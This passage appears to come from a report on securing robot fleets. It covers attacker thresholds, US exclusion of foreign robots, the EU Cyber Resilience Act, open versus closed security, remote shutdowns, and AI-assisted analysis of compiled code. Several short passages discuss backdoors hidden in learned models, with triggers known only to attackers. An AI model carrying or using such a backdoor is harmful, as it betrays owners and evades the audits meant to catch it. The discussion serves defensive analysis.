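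Suppose a community has 90 honest members and fails once a third of its members are hostile. This threshold is common in theory, because many methods for reaching agreement among computers work only if fewer than a third are faulty. If H is the number of honest members and t is the threshold, the number of hostile identities that an attacker has to add is

H × t / (1 − t) = 90 × (1/3) / (2/3) = 45.

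An attacker who adds 45 hostile identities to a community of 90 honest members controls exactly a third of the resulting 135. If identities are free, the attacker only has to create them. If each identity needs a $300 device, the attacker has to spend $13,500, which would stop a bored teenager but probably not a criminal group or a rival company. To reach the same share in a community with 100,000 honest robots, the attacker would need 50,000 devices, costing $15 million.

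The price works as a defence only if each device gives the attacker just one identity. A car with 20 valid certificates could pose as 20 cars if an attacker could use all the certificates at once and receivers couldn't tell that they belonged to the same car. Three such cars would provide 60 identities, more than the 45 needed. Robust averaging of device reports has a similar weakness, because it also depends on attackers controlling only a limited share of the participants.

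Hijacking existing members can be much cheaper than adding new ones. The attacker would need to hijack only 30 of the 90, because each hijacking adds a hostile member and removes an honest one. If all 90 use the same device and it has a flaw that can be exploited over the network, the attacker would not have to buy the hardware, because the owners have already paid for it.

### When a member turns hostile

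None of the three approaches prevents a member from turning hostile or being taken over by an attacker after admission. A good reputation describes past behaviour, so an agent can earn one and then exploit it. A certificate shows that somebody has the right key, and an intruder who takes over the device can use that key. Vetting may establish that a company employs honest security staff, but an attacker who steals one employee's password gets that employee's access.

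A hijacked member can do more harm than a stranger if other members have relaxed their checks. The maker can renew certificates often, ask members to prove their identity again and use attestation to detect altered software at start-up. These measures shorten some attacks, but they don't detect an employee who misuses permitted access or an intruder who controls a program in memory.

The community therefore has to keep checking its members' work, even though this gives up some of the advantage of trusting them. Suppose members of the desktop grid send a random 5% of their work to a second, honest computer for comparison, and one member starts returning wrong results 20% of the time. Each piece of work then has a 1% chance of exposing that member (0.05 × 0.2), so on average it will have processed 100 pieces and returned 20 wrong results by the time a comparison catches it. Checking 10% would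 halve those numbers but double the computing time used for checks.

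## Legal barriers: excluding suppliers by origin or testing the product

A government can control which fleets of robots enter the country, in addition to the maker's own control over which robots join its fleet. It can exclude devices because of where a company builds them or who controls the company, or it can require every product to meet the same security rules. For drones, routers and robots, the United States has mostly used exclusion. The European Union has relied on product security rules and is now considering exclusion as well.

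### From named companies to whole categories

Almost every device that gives off radio waves needs an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before anyone may import, market or sell it. The FCC also keeps the Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Equipment on the list can't get a new authorisation, which effectively bans new models.

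The first entries, in March 2021, named companies such as Huawei and ZTE. On 22 December 2025, the FCC instead listed all drones and critical drone components produced abroad, whoever makes them. It added foreign-produced consumer routers on 23 March 2026, and foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters on 28 July 2026. Power inverters convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid.

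The law requires the FCC to update the list when a qualified national security body sends it a determination, so the FCC doesn't judge the risk itself. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent its determination about robots on 27 July, and the FCC updated the list the next day. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that hostile actors could use data from robots to watch Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind".

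### Which robots count, and which are foreign

A robot is covered only if it meets every part of the definition. It must move on the ground and work at a distance from a human operator, following commands or its own sensors. It must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote commands. Model weights count as software, whether they run on the robot or on a server.

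These thresholds are low. A 3.5-pound vacuum with a 2-pound dock is heavy enough, and almost any Wi-Fi connection is fast enough. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet the definition (K&L Gates, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, 2026). On 20 August it added that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses, may count even if they only follow fixed paths (Crowell & Moring, *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026). The definition excludes road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and robots fixed in one place, such as arms on a factory line.

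A robot is foreign-produced if it fails a test borrowed from the Buy American rules for government purchases. To pass, it must be manufactured in the United States, and US components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If a US-made robot has $5,000 of components and $3,400 of that is for US components, the share is 68%. The robot passes in 2028 but fails in 2029 unless the maker shifts about $350 more of that spending to US components. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that components from allied countries count as foreign.

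Lawyers differ on how strict the test is. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* points out that the Buy American rules waive the component requirement for commercially available off-the-shelf products. K&L Gates, working from the FCC's published answers, describes the 65% threshold without that exception. If the FCC allows the exception, the listing might not cover a robot assembled in Ohio entirely from Chinese parts.

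Under the listing, model weights help determine whether a machine is an advanced robotic device, but not whether it is foreign. Sidley observes that the test for foreign origin depends on hardware. A robot built in Ohio with enough US parts would pass even if a company in Shanghai had trained its model, and a robot assembled in a German factory would fail even if its model came from California.

The three listings use different tests:

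| | Drones | Routers | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of listing | 22 December 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
| What makes a product foreign | Production abroad, at first with no definition | Any major stage abroad, including design | Failing the Buy American test |
| Who can exempt a foreign model | Department of War or Homeland Security | Department of War or Homeland Security | Department of War only |
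| Other exceptions | Toy drones; until January 2028, drones on a Pentagon-cleared list and drones that pass the Buy American test | None | None |

### Exemptions and robots already on sale

The maker of a foreign robot can ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for a conditional approval. Applications close on 1 January 2028. The maker must disclose its owners, list the robot's components and submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with planned hiring, factory space and investment. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the department considers whether the product threatens national security or the supply chain, and whether the company is committed to US manufacturing. The law firm thinks a maker that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to succeed, whatever it promises.

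By late October, at least seven companies had approvals for robots, including Husqvarna of Sweden, T-Robotics of South Korea and Matic Robots of California, which makes a robotic floor cleaner. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that some approvals covered a whole product family or class. The robot approvals had no expiry date, but they last only as long as the company follows its plan for US production and the government's updated vetting finds no problem. *FCC Clears More Drones, Inverters, Robots From Covered List* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported further exemptions on 2 November.

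The July listing doesn't affect robots that people already own, purchases by the federal government, or continued sales of models that the FCC authorised earlier. But under FCC rules the maker of a listed product can't normally change it, even to fix a security flaw. On the day of the listing, the FCC therefore waived that rule until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that protect consumers.

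Hardware changes still need individual permission. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC first gave such permission for robots on 22 October, allowing Intel to make changes over one year to guided vehicles in its factories. Details of the changes are secret, so other companies can't learn much from the notice.

Companies named on the list face stricter treatment. According to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), the FCC moved in June to stop imports of their older models too, including models it had approved. Since 13 October, the FCC also can't authorise a device that contains a processor or similar component from a named company if that company couldn't get the finished device authorised itself. Nine days later, the FCC announced it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they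 contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. According to Legal 500, no complete list of affected chip makers exists, so even a careful manufacturer could make a mistake.

This rule doesn't cover parts from every foreign robot maker, because the robot listing identifies products by where they were produced and names no companies. But the FCC has proposed further restrictions. K&L Gates reports that one would cut the number of foreign robots a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40.

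### Other rules based on origin

The US Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule, in effect since March 2025, restricts suppliers based on who controls them. It covers companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, even if they make their products elsewhere. A carmaker under Chinese control can't avoid the rule by building its connected cars in the United States. The rule bars these companies' software for automated driving and outside communication from passenger cars, starting with model year 2027. The software ban already applies because 2027 models are on sale. The ban on communication hardware begins with model year 2030.

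The rule covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Sidley reports that Commerce plans to deal with commercial vehicles separately. Unlike the robot listing, the rule gave companies time to change suppliers. It also doesn't treat a German supplier as a threat just because its factory is abroad.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed similar powers in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The Commission could identify countries that pose a cybersecurity concern and restrict high-risk suppliers from them in 18 critical sectors. Mobile network operators would have up to 36 months to remove key components from these suppliers. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, and the details could change. Many member states already restrict Huawei and ZTE in their 5G networks under their own laws.

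China has restricted foreign devices too. In 2021, its military barred Tesla cars from some of its sites because of their cameras, and some government offices and local authorities later did the same. In April 2024, a Chinese industry association announced that Tesla's Shanghai-built models met national data-security requirements, and Tesla said that local authorities had lifted their restrictions. The product check helped to reopen a market that officials had partly closed because of the maker's origin. The rules for military sites are harder to establish because China publishes little about them.

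### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to nearly all products that connect to another device or a network, and it sets the same requirements for Chinese and European makers. It covers hardware and software, including cloud services that the maker provides and the product needs for one of its functions. The cloud coverage is important for household robots because the faults in the DJI, Eiliko and SharkNinja services were on the server side.

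The act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, a maker must assess a product's security risks before selling it and design the product to address them. It can't release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and safeguards for the confidentiality and integrity of its data, programs and commands.

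The maker's duties continue after the sale. It must keep a list of the product's software components, give outsiders a way to report flaws, and repair vulnerabilities without delay. Security updates are normally free, and they install automatically where that makes sense, unless the owner opts out. The maker sets a support period of at least five years, or less if the product will be in use for a shorter time.

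The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, and it also covers products that went on sale earlier. A robot maker that learns criminals are exploiting a flaw in its robots must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours of finding out. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notice.

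This reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw, so a well-meaning researcher's use of one doesn't trigger it. On the public facts, neither DJI nor SharkNinja would have had to report. From December 2027, the same flaws would probably breach the requirement to prevent unauthorised access. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

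The weak point is that most makers will check their own products. An ordinary robot vacuum would probably need only an internal assessment, after which the maker declares that it complies. Certain "important" products, including routers, security cameras and internet-connected toys that talk with children, need an outside assessment unless the maker follows recognised standards. A maker that never thought to test whether one owner's token works on another owner's robot may also miss this in an internal assessment. But a regulator can demand the paperwork and order a recall, which gives the maker a reason to check more carefully.

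The act also offers weak protection against flaws in what a model has learned. It requires makers to protect data and programs from tampering, but a maker could do that conscientiously and still miss a backdoor that came with a borrowed model.

### Rules for cars

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out cars that fall under the EU's vehicle approval system, because two United Nations regulations already cover them. These regulations have applied to new types of vehicle in the EU since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

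Under Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, a carmaker must first show an approval authority that it can identify risks, manage its suppliers, and detect and respond to attacks throughout a vehicle's life. The certificate confirming this lasts at most three years. The authority then examines each type of vehicle, including how the carmaker has dealt with a list of known threats, such as attacks through its servers and update system. The carmaker must report on its monitoring at least once a year.

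Regulation 156 covers software updates. The carmaker must protect updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle type uses and determine whether a change affects features the authority approved. It must also inform the owner about updates. If an update fails, the car must go back to its previous software or be left in a safe state.

The United States doesn't use these regulations. Its carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal guidance on car cybersecurity is voluntary. China has required cybersecurity and update protections for new vehicle types since January 2026, under national standards similar to the UN rules. A Chinese carmaker can therefore pass a security approval in Germany and sell a car there that US law would exclude because of the company's ownership.

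### An order that arrives after the test

Supporters of exclusion argue that testing a product can't predict what a government will later demand of its supplier. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Since September 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, possibly before customers have a fix.

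Suppose a foreign robot model passes a thorough test in March, and in June the maker's government orders the maker to send altered software to the robots in 30 officials' homes. The maker signs the software with its genuine key, so the robots accept it. The March test was accurate but didn't cover this software. The maker doesn't need a hidden function, because the robots already have cameras and microphones, and it has a legitimate way to send them commands.

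An incident with power inverters shows that suppliers have this sort of control. According to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026), the agencies cited a foreign manufacturer that had remotely disabled inverters after a dispute with a US distributor. The motive was apparently commercial, so the case isn't evidence of a state order. But a government that could command the manufacturer could have inverters disabled in the same way.

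Supporters also want to act early. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that the government has acted before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment became in networks. Congress has provided nearly $5 billion to help smaller US carriers replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Good espionage leaves little proof, so waiting for evidence that robots had been misused might have led to a similar cost.

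The argument is persuasive, but product rules can still help against state orders. A law could require makers to list every software release in a public log, as Apple does for its cloud servers. If robots refused unlisted software, a special version for 30 homes would at least be visible. It could also require a second signature from a company outside the maker's country. The Cyber Resilience Act requires neither. These measures would make secret orders harder to carry out, though an order to exploit an existing flaw, or to hand over video the maker already receives, could still succeed.

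### Ordinary errors

Critics reply that the evidence in the robot determination points to a different problem, common programming or design errors. Of the three security reports the agencies cited, one matches the DJI case and another describes UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack on Unitree's robots. Both involved such errors, and SharkNinja, a US company, made one much like DJI's.

The listing would cover a new Shark vacuum if SharkNinja built it abroad. But moving assembly to the US wouldn't correct the permissions on a cloud server, and a vacuum with enough US parts could have the same fault.

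The third report, on CloudSail, is better evidence for the supporters. CloudSail is a remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog that gave full control to anyone with the right key. According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*, the agencies described it as an apparent pre-installed backdoor. Such undisclosed access is worse than a missing check, but a carelessly protected maintenance service would look much the same from outside, so the report doesn't establish that anyone intended to spy.

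The Hacker News also notes that the FCC's documents mention no confirmed campaign of attacks on robots or inverters in use. A preventive rule may still be justified, but without such evidence the size of the risk is hard to judge. A hostile state also doesn't need to control a manufacturer to exploit its devices. Volt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese state, hid its attacks on US infrastructure by using hijacked home and office routers, most of them old models from the American companies Cisco and Netgear.

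Some decisions also look more like industrial policy than security. The Department of War said in August that foreign inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit don't pose the unacceptable risk. It reasoned that Congress and the president had decided to treat such inverters as domestic for the credit, according to a passage quoted in the FCC's August notice (FCC, 2026). But eligibility for a tax credit doesn't change who can switch an inverter off. The requirement for robot makers to promise jobs and factory space raises similar doubts, although domestic production could make shortages less likely in a crisis. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the listing, acknowledges that it also works as industrial policy.

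CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, estimates that the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions could also cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the proposed rules take effect. CCIA opposes the broad restrictions and wants the FCC to target identifiable threats instead, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Its Disruptive Competition Project argues that equipment from a close ally doesn't raise the same security concerns.

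Supporters of exclusion are right that a product test can't rule out a future order, and supporters of testing are right that exclusion doesn't correct careless server code. The robot listing also fits its supporters' main argument poorly, because that argument is about who controls the software, the signing key and the servers. The table applies three sets of rules to four invented robots from companies that the Covered List doesn't name. The second column assumes that the US extended its connected vehicle rule to robots.

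| Robot | FCC robot listing | A rule like the one for cars | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, made in China | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed if secure |
| German company, made in Germany | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed if secure |
| Made in Ohio with 80% US parts; a Chinese company writes the software and runs the servers | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed if secure |
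| US company, made in Ohio with 80% US parts; one owner's token opens every robot | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

Under the current US listing, a foreign government could exploit the third robot most easily. The department asks about the origin of a robot's software when it considers a conditional approval, but this robot wouldn't need one. A rule based on control would exclude it without excluding the German robot.

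Households are probably more at risk from faults like the fourth robot's, since researchers keep finding them. A military base or power company has more reason to worry about a state giving orders to a supplier, and may reasonably refuse a supplier that passes every test. A government could therefore apply product rules to everyone and exclude only suppliers under a hostile state's control, starting with the most sensitive places. The EU may end up with a similar system if it adopts the Commission's proposal.

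Exclusion also does nothing about the robots already in American homes. The FCC's waiver lets their makers keep sending software updates, and a foreign state could order the makers to misuse that channel. Blocking the updates would leave known flaws unpatched, so other attackers could exploit them.

### Challenges in court

A company that thinks its exclusion was a mistake has few quick ways to contest it. In February 2026, DJI asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to review the FCC's decision to add its products to the Covered List. DJI (2026) argued that the FCC had exceeded its legal authority, failed to follow required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and due process.

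In March, the FCC (2026) asked the court to dismiss DJI's case as premature, arguing that FCC staff had made the listing and that DJI first had to seek review by the full commission. The FCC's staff also announced the robot listing, so a robot maker that sued could face the same objection. A company might lose a year of sales before any judge considered the evidence.

DJI has had more success against a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. On 14 August, another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ordered a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on it. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, report that the lower court had wrongly relied only on the unclassified record. The appeals court found no publicly stated reason for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence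 industry. The ruling left DJI on the list, and the government may still be able to justify the listing with classified evidence.

McNabb (2026) points out that the August ruling doesn't affect the FCC's separate restrictions on drones. On 10 November, Legal 500 still described the drone, router and robot listings as in force.

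## What closing a system costs in security

Locks, membership rules and import bans keep out some attackers, but also people who might have found a flaw, repaired a robot or kept it running after its maker went out of business. Closing a system makes the fleet safer only if it hinders attackers more than defenders, which depends partly on what the maker needs to keep secret.

### A design that the enemy can buy

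In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, as translated in Financial Cryptography's *Kerckhoffs' 6 principles from 1883* (2004), is that a system must not need to be secret and must be able to "fall into the hands of the enemy without inconvenience". The third is partly that users must be able to change the key whenever they like. An army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys quickly, but it may need years to replace the design.

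An attacker can get hold of a household robot by buying one. Giving each robot a separate key passes Kerckhoffs's test, because the maker can cancel the key of a robot that somebody has taken apart, whereas the encryption key that several Unitree models shared failed it. Model weights are harder to classify. The maker can send out new weights, but a thief can keep studying the old ones, and an attack built on them may also work on the new ones.

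Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a maker can keep its software secret as long as the robots stay safe when the secret gets out. The secrecy may still slow attackers, but it also slows honest testers.

### Why secrecy can help both sides equally

In 2002, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that under ideal conditions these two effects cancel out. His model starts with a large program that contains many bugs. Bug i has a small chance εᵢ of showing itself in any hour of testing, so the chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−εᵢt). The rate at which the remaining bugs cause failures is

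E = Σ εᵢ e^(−εᵢt) ≈ K/t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Testers find the obvious bugs first and then need longer and longer to find each of the rest. Doubling the hours of testing therefore only halves the failure rate.

Suppose K is 5 and testers have spent 100,000 hours on a robot's software, whose source code is public. The remaining flaws turn up at a rate of 5/100,000 an hour, so an attacker needs 20,000 hours on average to find one. If the software had been closed from the start, and this made every flaw ten times harder to find, the testers' 100,000 hours would have achieved only as much as 10,000 hours on open software. Enough flaws would remain for somebody with the source code to find one in 2,000 hours on average. But the attacker, like the testers, would lack the source code and work ten times more slowly, so the average would still be 20,000 hours.

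Three years later, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) recalled that this had dismayed people, who took it to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. But he was interested in how real systems depart from the ideal.

The model assumes that there are enough bugs to treat statistically, that people test at random, that every bug found is fixed without adding new ones, and that closing the system slows attackers and defenders equally. Most of these assumptions fail for a fleet of devices that one maker can update overnight. Some of the failures favor closed systems, and others favor open ones.

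The maker of a closed system still has the source code, so closure doesn't slow its own testing. If the maker's staff did all 100,000 hours of testing with that code, the attacker in the example would need 200,000 hours. Anderson answers that tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the staff, so the staff's advantage fades. This argument is less convincing for robots, because the owners of 100,000 robots use them every day but hardly any will ever try their own token on a neighbour's robot. Secrecy may therefore give a real benefit to a maker that searches its own code hard, but it gives very little to one that doesn't.

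Overnight updates also make repairs faster than in 2002, if the company decides to fix the flaw. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. His own team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all that time arguing about which department was to blame. Fast updates come from central control rather than secrecy, so a maker could publish its code and still update every robot overnight. Frequent updates also bring new code that nobody has tested for long.

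The assumption about random testing fails in a way that helps the attacker. Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who spends a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular bug first. A backdoor in a model is worse, because the attacker already knows the trigger. Publishing the robot's code wouldn't help much against a backdoor, because outsiders would need the records of its training data.

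### Outside researchers

Outsiders found the flaws in the Shark vacuums, the Eiliko toy and Unitree's robots. DJI says its own staff found the Romo flaw before Azdoufal did. Outsiders probably contribute less than the public record suggests, because companies seldom announce flaws that they find and fix themselves. Still, several makers sold products with faults that one person could find in their spare time.

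Open systems are easier to inspect for security flaws. Trend Micro's *Distributed Energy Generation Gateway (In)Security* examined devices from five makers of home solar equipment and singled out Victron Energy because its published source code had allowed "a very detailed inspection".

Researchers who study closed systems face legal risk as well as technical difficulty. In 2017, Kevin Finisterre, who later worked on the Unitree research, found that DJI had left secret keys on a public code-sharing site, which exposed customers' flight records and identity documents. DJI offered him $30,000, then proposed terms that he thought would silence him and sent a letter that mentioned the US computer crime law. He turned down the money and published his account. DJI said he had refused its standard terms.

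Volkswagen went further in 2013 and persuaded England's High Court to block a paper by Flavio Garcia and two colleagues about weaknesses in a chip meant to stop thieves from starting a car. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed. Volkswagen argued that publication would help car thieves, which is the best argument that makers of closed systems have. It was reasonable in that case because the company couldn't quickly replace the flawed hardware in millions of cars. The argument is much weaker when a maker can fix its server in an afternoon. Laflamme published his attack on the Unitree humanoid only after the company had added the missing check.

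US law now protects some of this research. A copyright exemption, last renewed in 2024, lets people who test security in good faith break digital locks on devices they have lawfully acquired. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the computer crime law. However, this policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and the copyright exemption doesn't permit testing somebody else's server. The law therefore protects researchers least when they test servers, where the DJI, Shark and Eiliko faults were.

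The maker of a closed system can hire testers and pay rewards instead of relying on unsolicited help. This works if the company is willing to hear bad news. But hired testers usually examine only what the contract covers, and the company may not pay anyone to look for a fault it hasn't thought of.

### A maker that can switch the product off

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling their owners to contact the dealer. According to The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say*, a commission Congress created to monitor threats from China says Deye disabled the devices amid a contract dispute. This is probably the incident US agencies cited when they added foreign inverters to the Covered List.

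Deye denies controlling the devices remotely. It says in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and that its contracts forbid US sales of models without American safety certification. Deye also says the message appeared on only "a few inverters", but Just Security writes that the manufacturer disabled devices "nationwide". EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival maker, says the messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests that safety wasn't the only motive. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that only Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. Either a remote command or an automatic check that has to contact a server could explain this.

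Either way, a rule that Deye had built in stopped the owners from using equipment they had paid for. Sol-Ark, an American brand whose own inverters contain Deye's hardware and software, said the disabled units weren't its products and offered the owners replacements at a reduced price.

Vehicle makers have similar power. In November 2025, Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, reported that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach the battery and power controls of its buses over the mobile network and could in theory stop them. Ruter didn't report that Yutong had done so. On a smaller scale, the engineer Harishankar Narayanan wrote in 2025 that his iLife robot vacuum stopped working after he blocked it from sending data to its maker, and that he found a remote shutdown command in its log. The evidence for this is mainly his own account.

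Makers can point to good uses of the same power. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine but, according to CNN, couldn't use it when it reached Chechnya because it had been locked remotely. Deye's control may also have been used for safety in Germany. heise online's *Balcony power plants* describes an automatic update that stopped some small solar systems, apparently mostly those without a required external relay. Owners couldn't refuse the update, which arrived even where they had blocked a particular address in their firewall.

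The danger grows with the number of devices. According to DW, a handful of Chinese manufacturers have supplied inverters for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. An expert it quotes says that control of roughly 10 gigawatts, less than 5% of that capacity, could cause major disruption to the grid. DW also says there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

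An outsider might also take over the maker's controls. After the shutdowns, EG4 assured owners of its commitment to them. A later US government advisory, CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)*, warns that several EG4 models could download code without checking its integrity, and that an attacker could install malicious firmware.

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't bear the full consequences of failure (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007). If somebody misuses a robot maker's remote stop, the maker may lose some sales, but the household has a 60-kilogram machine stuck on the stairs.

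### When the maker stops

A closed device also depends on its maker staying in business and continuing to support it. The German company Vorwerk closed its robot vacuum subsidiary, Neato, in 2023 and promised at least five more years of cloud service. In October 2025, it announced that it would turn the servers off early. The vacuums still clean when somebody presses the button, but the app no longer works.

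Vorwerk said that security standards and regulations had changed and that it could no longer run the old systems safely. This reason has some merit, because a neglected server that can command every vacuum is dangerous, and turning it off prevents attackers from using it to control the vacuums. But owners had no way to move their vacuums to another server. Neato's vacuums could still clean offline, which might not be true of a humanoid's main job if it runs part of its model in the cloud.

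Some products stay connected after their makers stop supporting them. On 25 October 2025, Google ended support for its first two generations of Nest Learning Thermostat, the oldest of which dated from 2011. They still controlled the heating but lost their connection to the app and stopped getting updates. Cody Kociemba, a developer who built a replacement service for them, discovered that they were still sending data to Google. Attackers can still target such a device, and nobody is preparing fixes for it. Most of the Cisco and Netgear routers that Volt Typhoon used had also stopped getting updates.

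Import bans could create more such devices if a maker that can't sell new models stops updating its old ones. The FCC's waiver allows updates but doesn't require them.

### Repair and competition

In 2022, several trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag refused to start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group, who reported that the trains' software contained the map coordinates of rival workshops and would lock any train that stayed at one too long. Newag denied that it had written this code, said that interfering with a train's software endangered passengers, and sued the researchers.

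Makers have a legitimate concern about repairs by others. A careless repairer could disable the limit on how hard a robot's hand squeezes, and a thief could use repair tools to reset a stolen robot. But the maker doesn't need a monopoly on repairs to address these risks. It can check a repaired robot's limits before the robot moves and require the owner's approval for a reset.

Anderson expected this conflict. In his 2002 paper, he noted that some phones already refused to charge batteries from other makers. He also warned that attestation on personal computers would let dominant software companies shut out their rivals, and might threaten open systems such as Linux. This hasn't happened on most computers, many of which contain a security chip of the kind he described and still run Linux. It has come closer to happening on phones and games consoles, where the maker often decides which software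 may start.

In its 2024 report for Google, NCC Group compared open designs for AI devices, where the owner can choose the AI provider, with closed designs, where the device's maker has already chosen it. The table shows how the six risks NCC Group associates with the closed design apply to the invented fleet.

| Risk of a closed design | What could happen to the robots |
|---|---|
| Single point of failure | An outage or break-in at the maker affects every home |
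| Uniform devices | One flaw affects all the robots, as in any monoculture |
| Dependence on the maker's security | Owners have to wait for a fix, however slow the maker is |
| Harder compliance | A care home can't switch to a service that meets its privacy rules |
| Poor fit with other security tools | The owner can't install independent monitoring |
| Slower response to a new threat | The owner can't use another model while the maker repairs a flaw |

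NCC Group acknowledged that it hadn't yet seen these risks materialise in AI, so its list relies on comparisons with cloud services and office software. One of its examples shows that open systems can be compromised too. In 2024, somebody hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool. NCC Group points out that many versions of Linux escaped because they hadn't adopted the affected release. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who didn't work on the tool, noticed that some logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoor. He could have noticed the same delay in a closed product, but finding the cause would have been much harder.

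### AI that reads compiled software

Makers usually ship software in compiled form, which processors can run but people find very hard to read. Much of the protection of secrecy comes from this difficulty, which AI is reducing. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and had used that code to find flaws in closed-source software. This is Anthropic's claim about its own model, but less capable tools already help with such work, as one did when Azdoufal examined his Romo.

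A researcher who found a way to take over inverters made by AP Systems told pv magazine that the work took one hour with AI and would have taken about three days without it. If he meant eight-hour days, AI made him about 24 times faster. This is one person's estimate for one product, but Anderson's model shows what effect such a speedup could have.

The maker that had tested its closed software for 100,000 hours with the source code left an attacker without it needing 200,000 hours. If AI makes compiled code as easy to read as source code, the attacker needs 20,000 hours. If AI also makes the attacker 24 times faster, that falls to about 830. The maker can use the same tools. Another 100,000 hours of testing at 24 times the speed would bring its total to the equivalent of 2.5 million hours, and the attacker would then need about 21,000 hours, roughly as many as before the speedup. Anderson's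 symmetry can therefore return, but only if the maker does this extra testing and repairs everything it finds.

Repair could easily become slower than attack. AP Systems learned of the flaw in November 2025 and expected to need about three months to fix it, partly because it had to change its servers. The gap between an attack that takes an hour and a repair that takes three months matters more than whether the source code is public. Abandoned devices are in the worst position, because their flaws are getting easier to find and nobody repairs them. AI is also removing the little protection that secrecy used to give their owners.

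### Opening part of a system

A maker can let outsiders check some of what it does without publishing everything. It could, for example, keep a public log of software releases, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute, and extend it to remote shutdowns. If robots carried out a permanent shutdown command only after it appeared in the log, with the owners' identities hidden, outsiders could see whether the maker had sent one. In the Deye case, such a record could have shown whether the company had done so. Where an automatic check triggers the shutdown, the maker would also have to publish the rule behind it. Emergency stops would need an exception, because a robot that is crushing something has to stop without waiting for a log entry.

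Independent audits let outsiders examine a system without making its code public. They work best when the auditor chooses what to examine and can publish the results. In its review of Google's Private AI Compute, NCC Group warns that using NCC Group's services "does not guarantee the security of a system". Anderson and Moore wrote that some evaluation schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than ones chosen at random. A bad audit can do harm if people stop checking a system because it passed.

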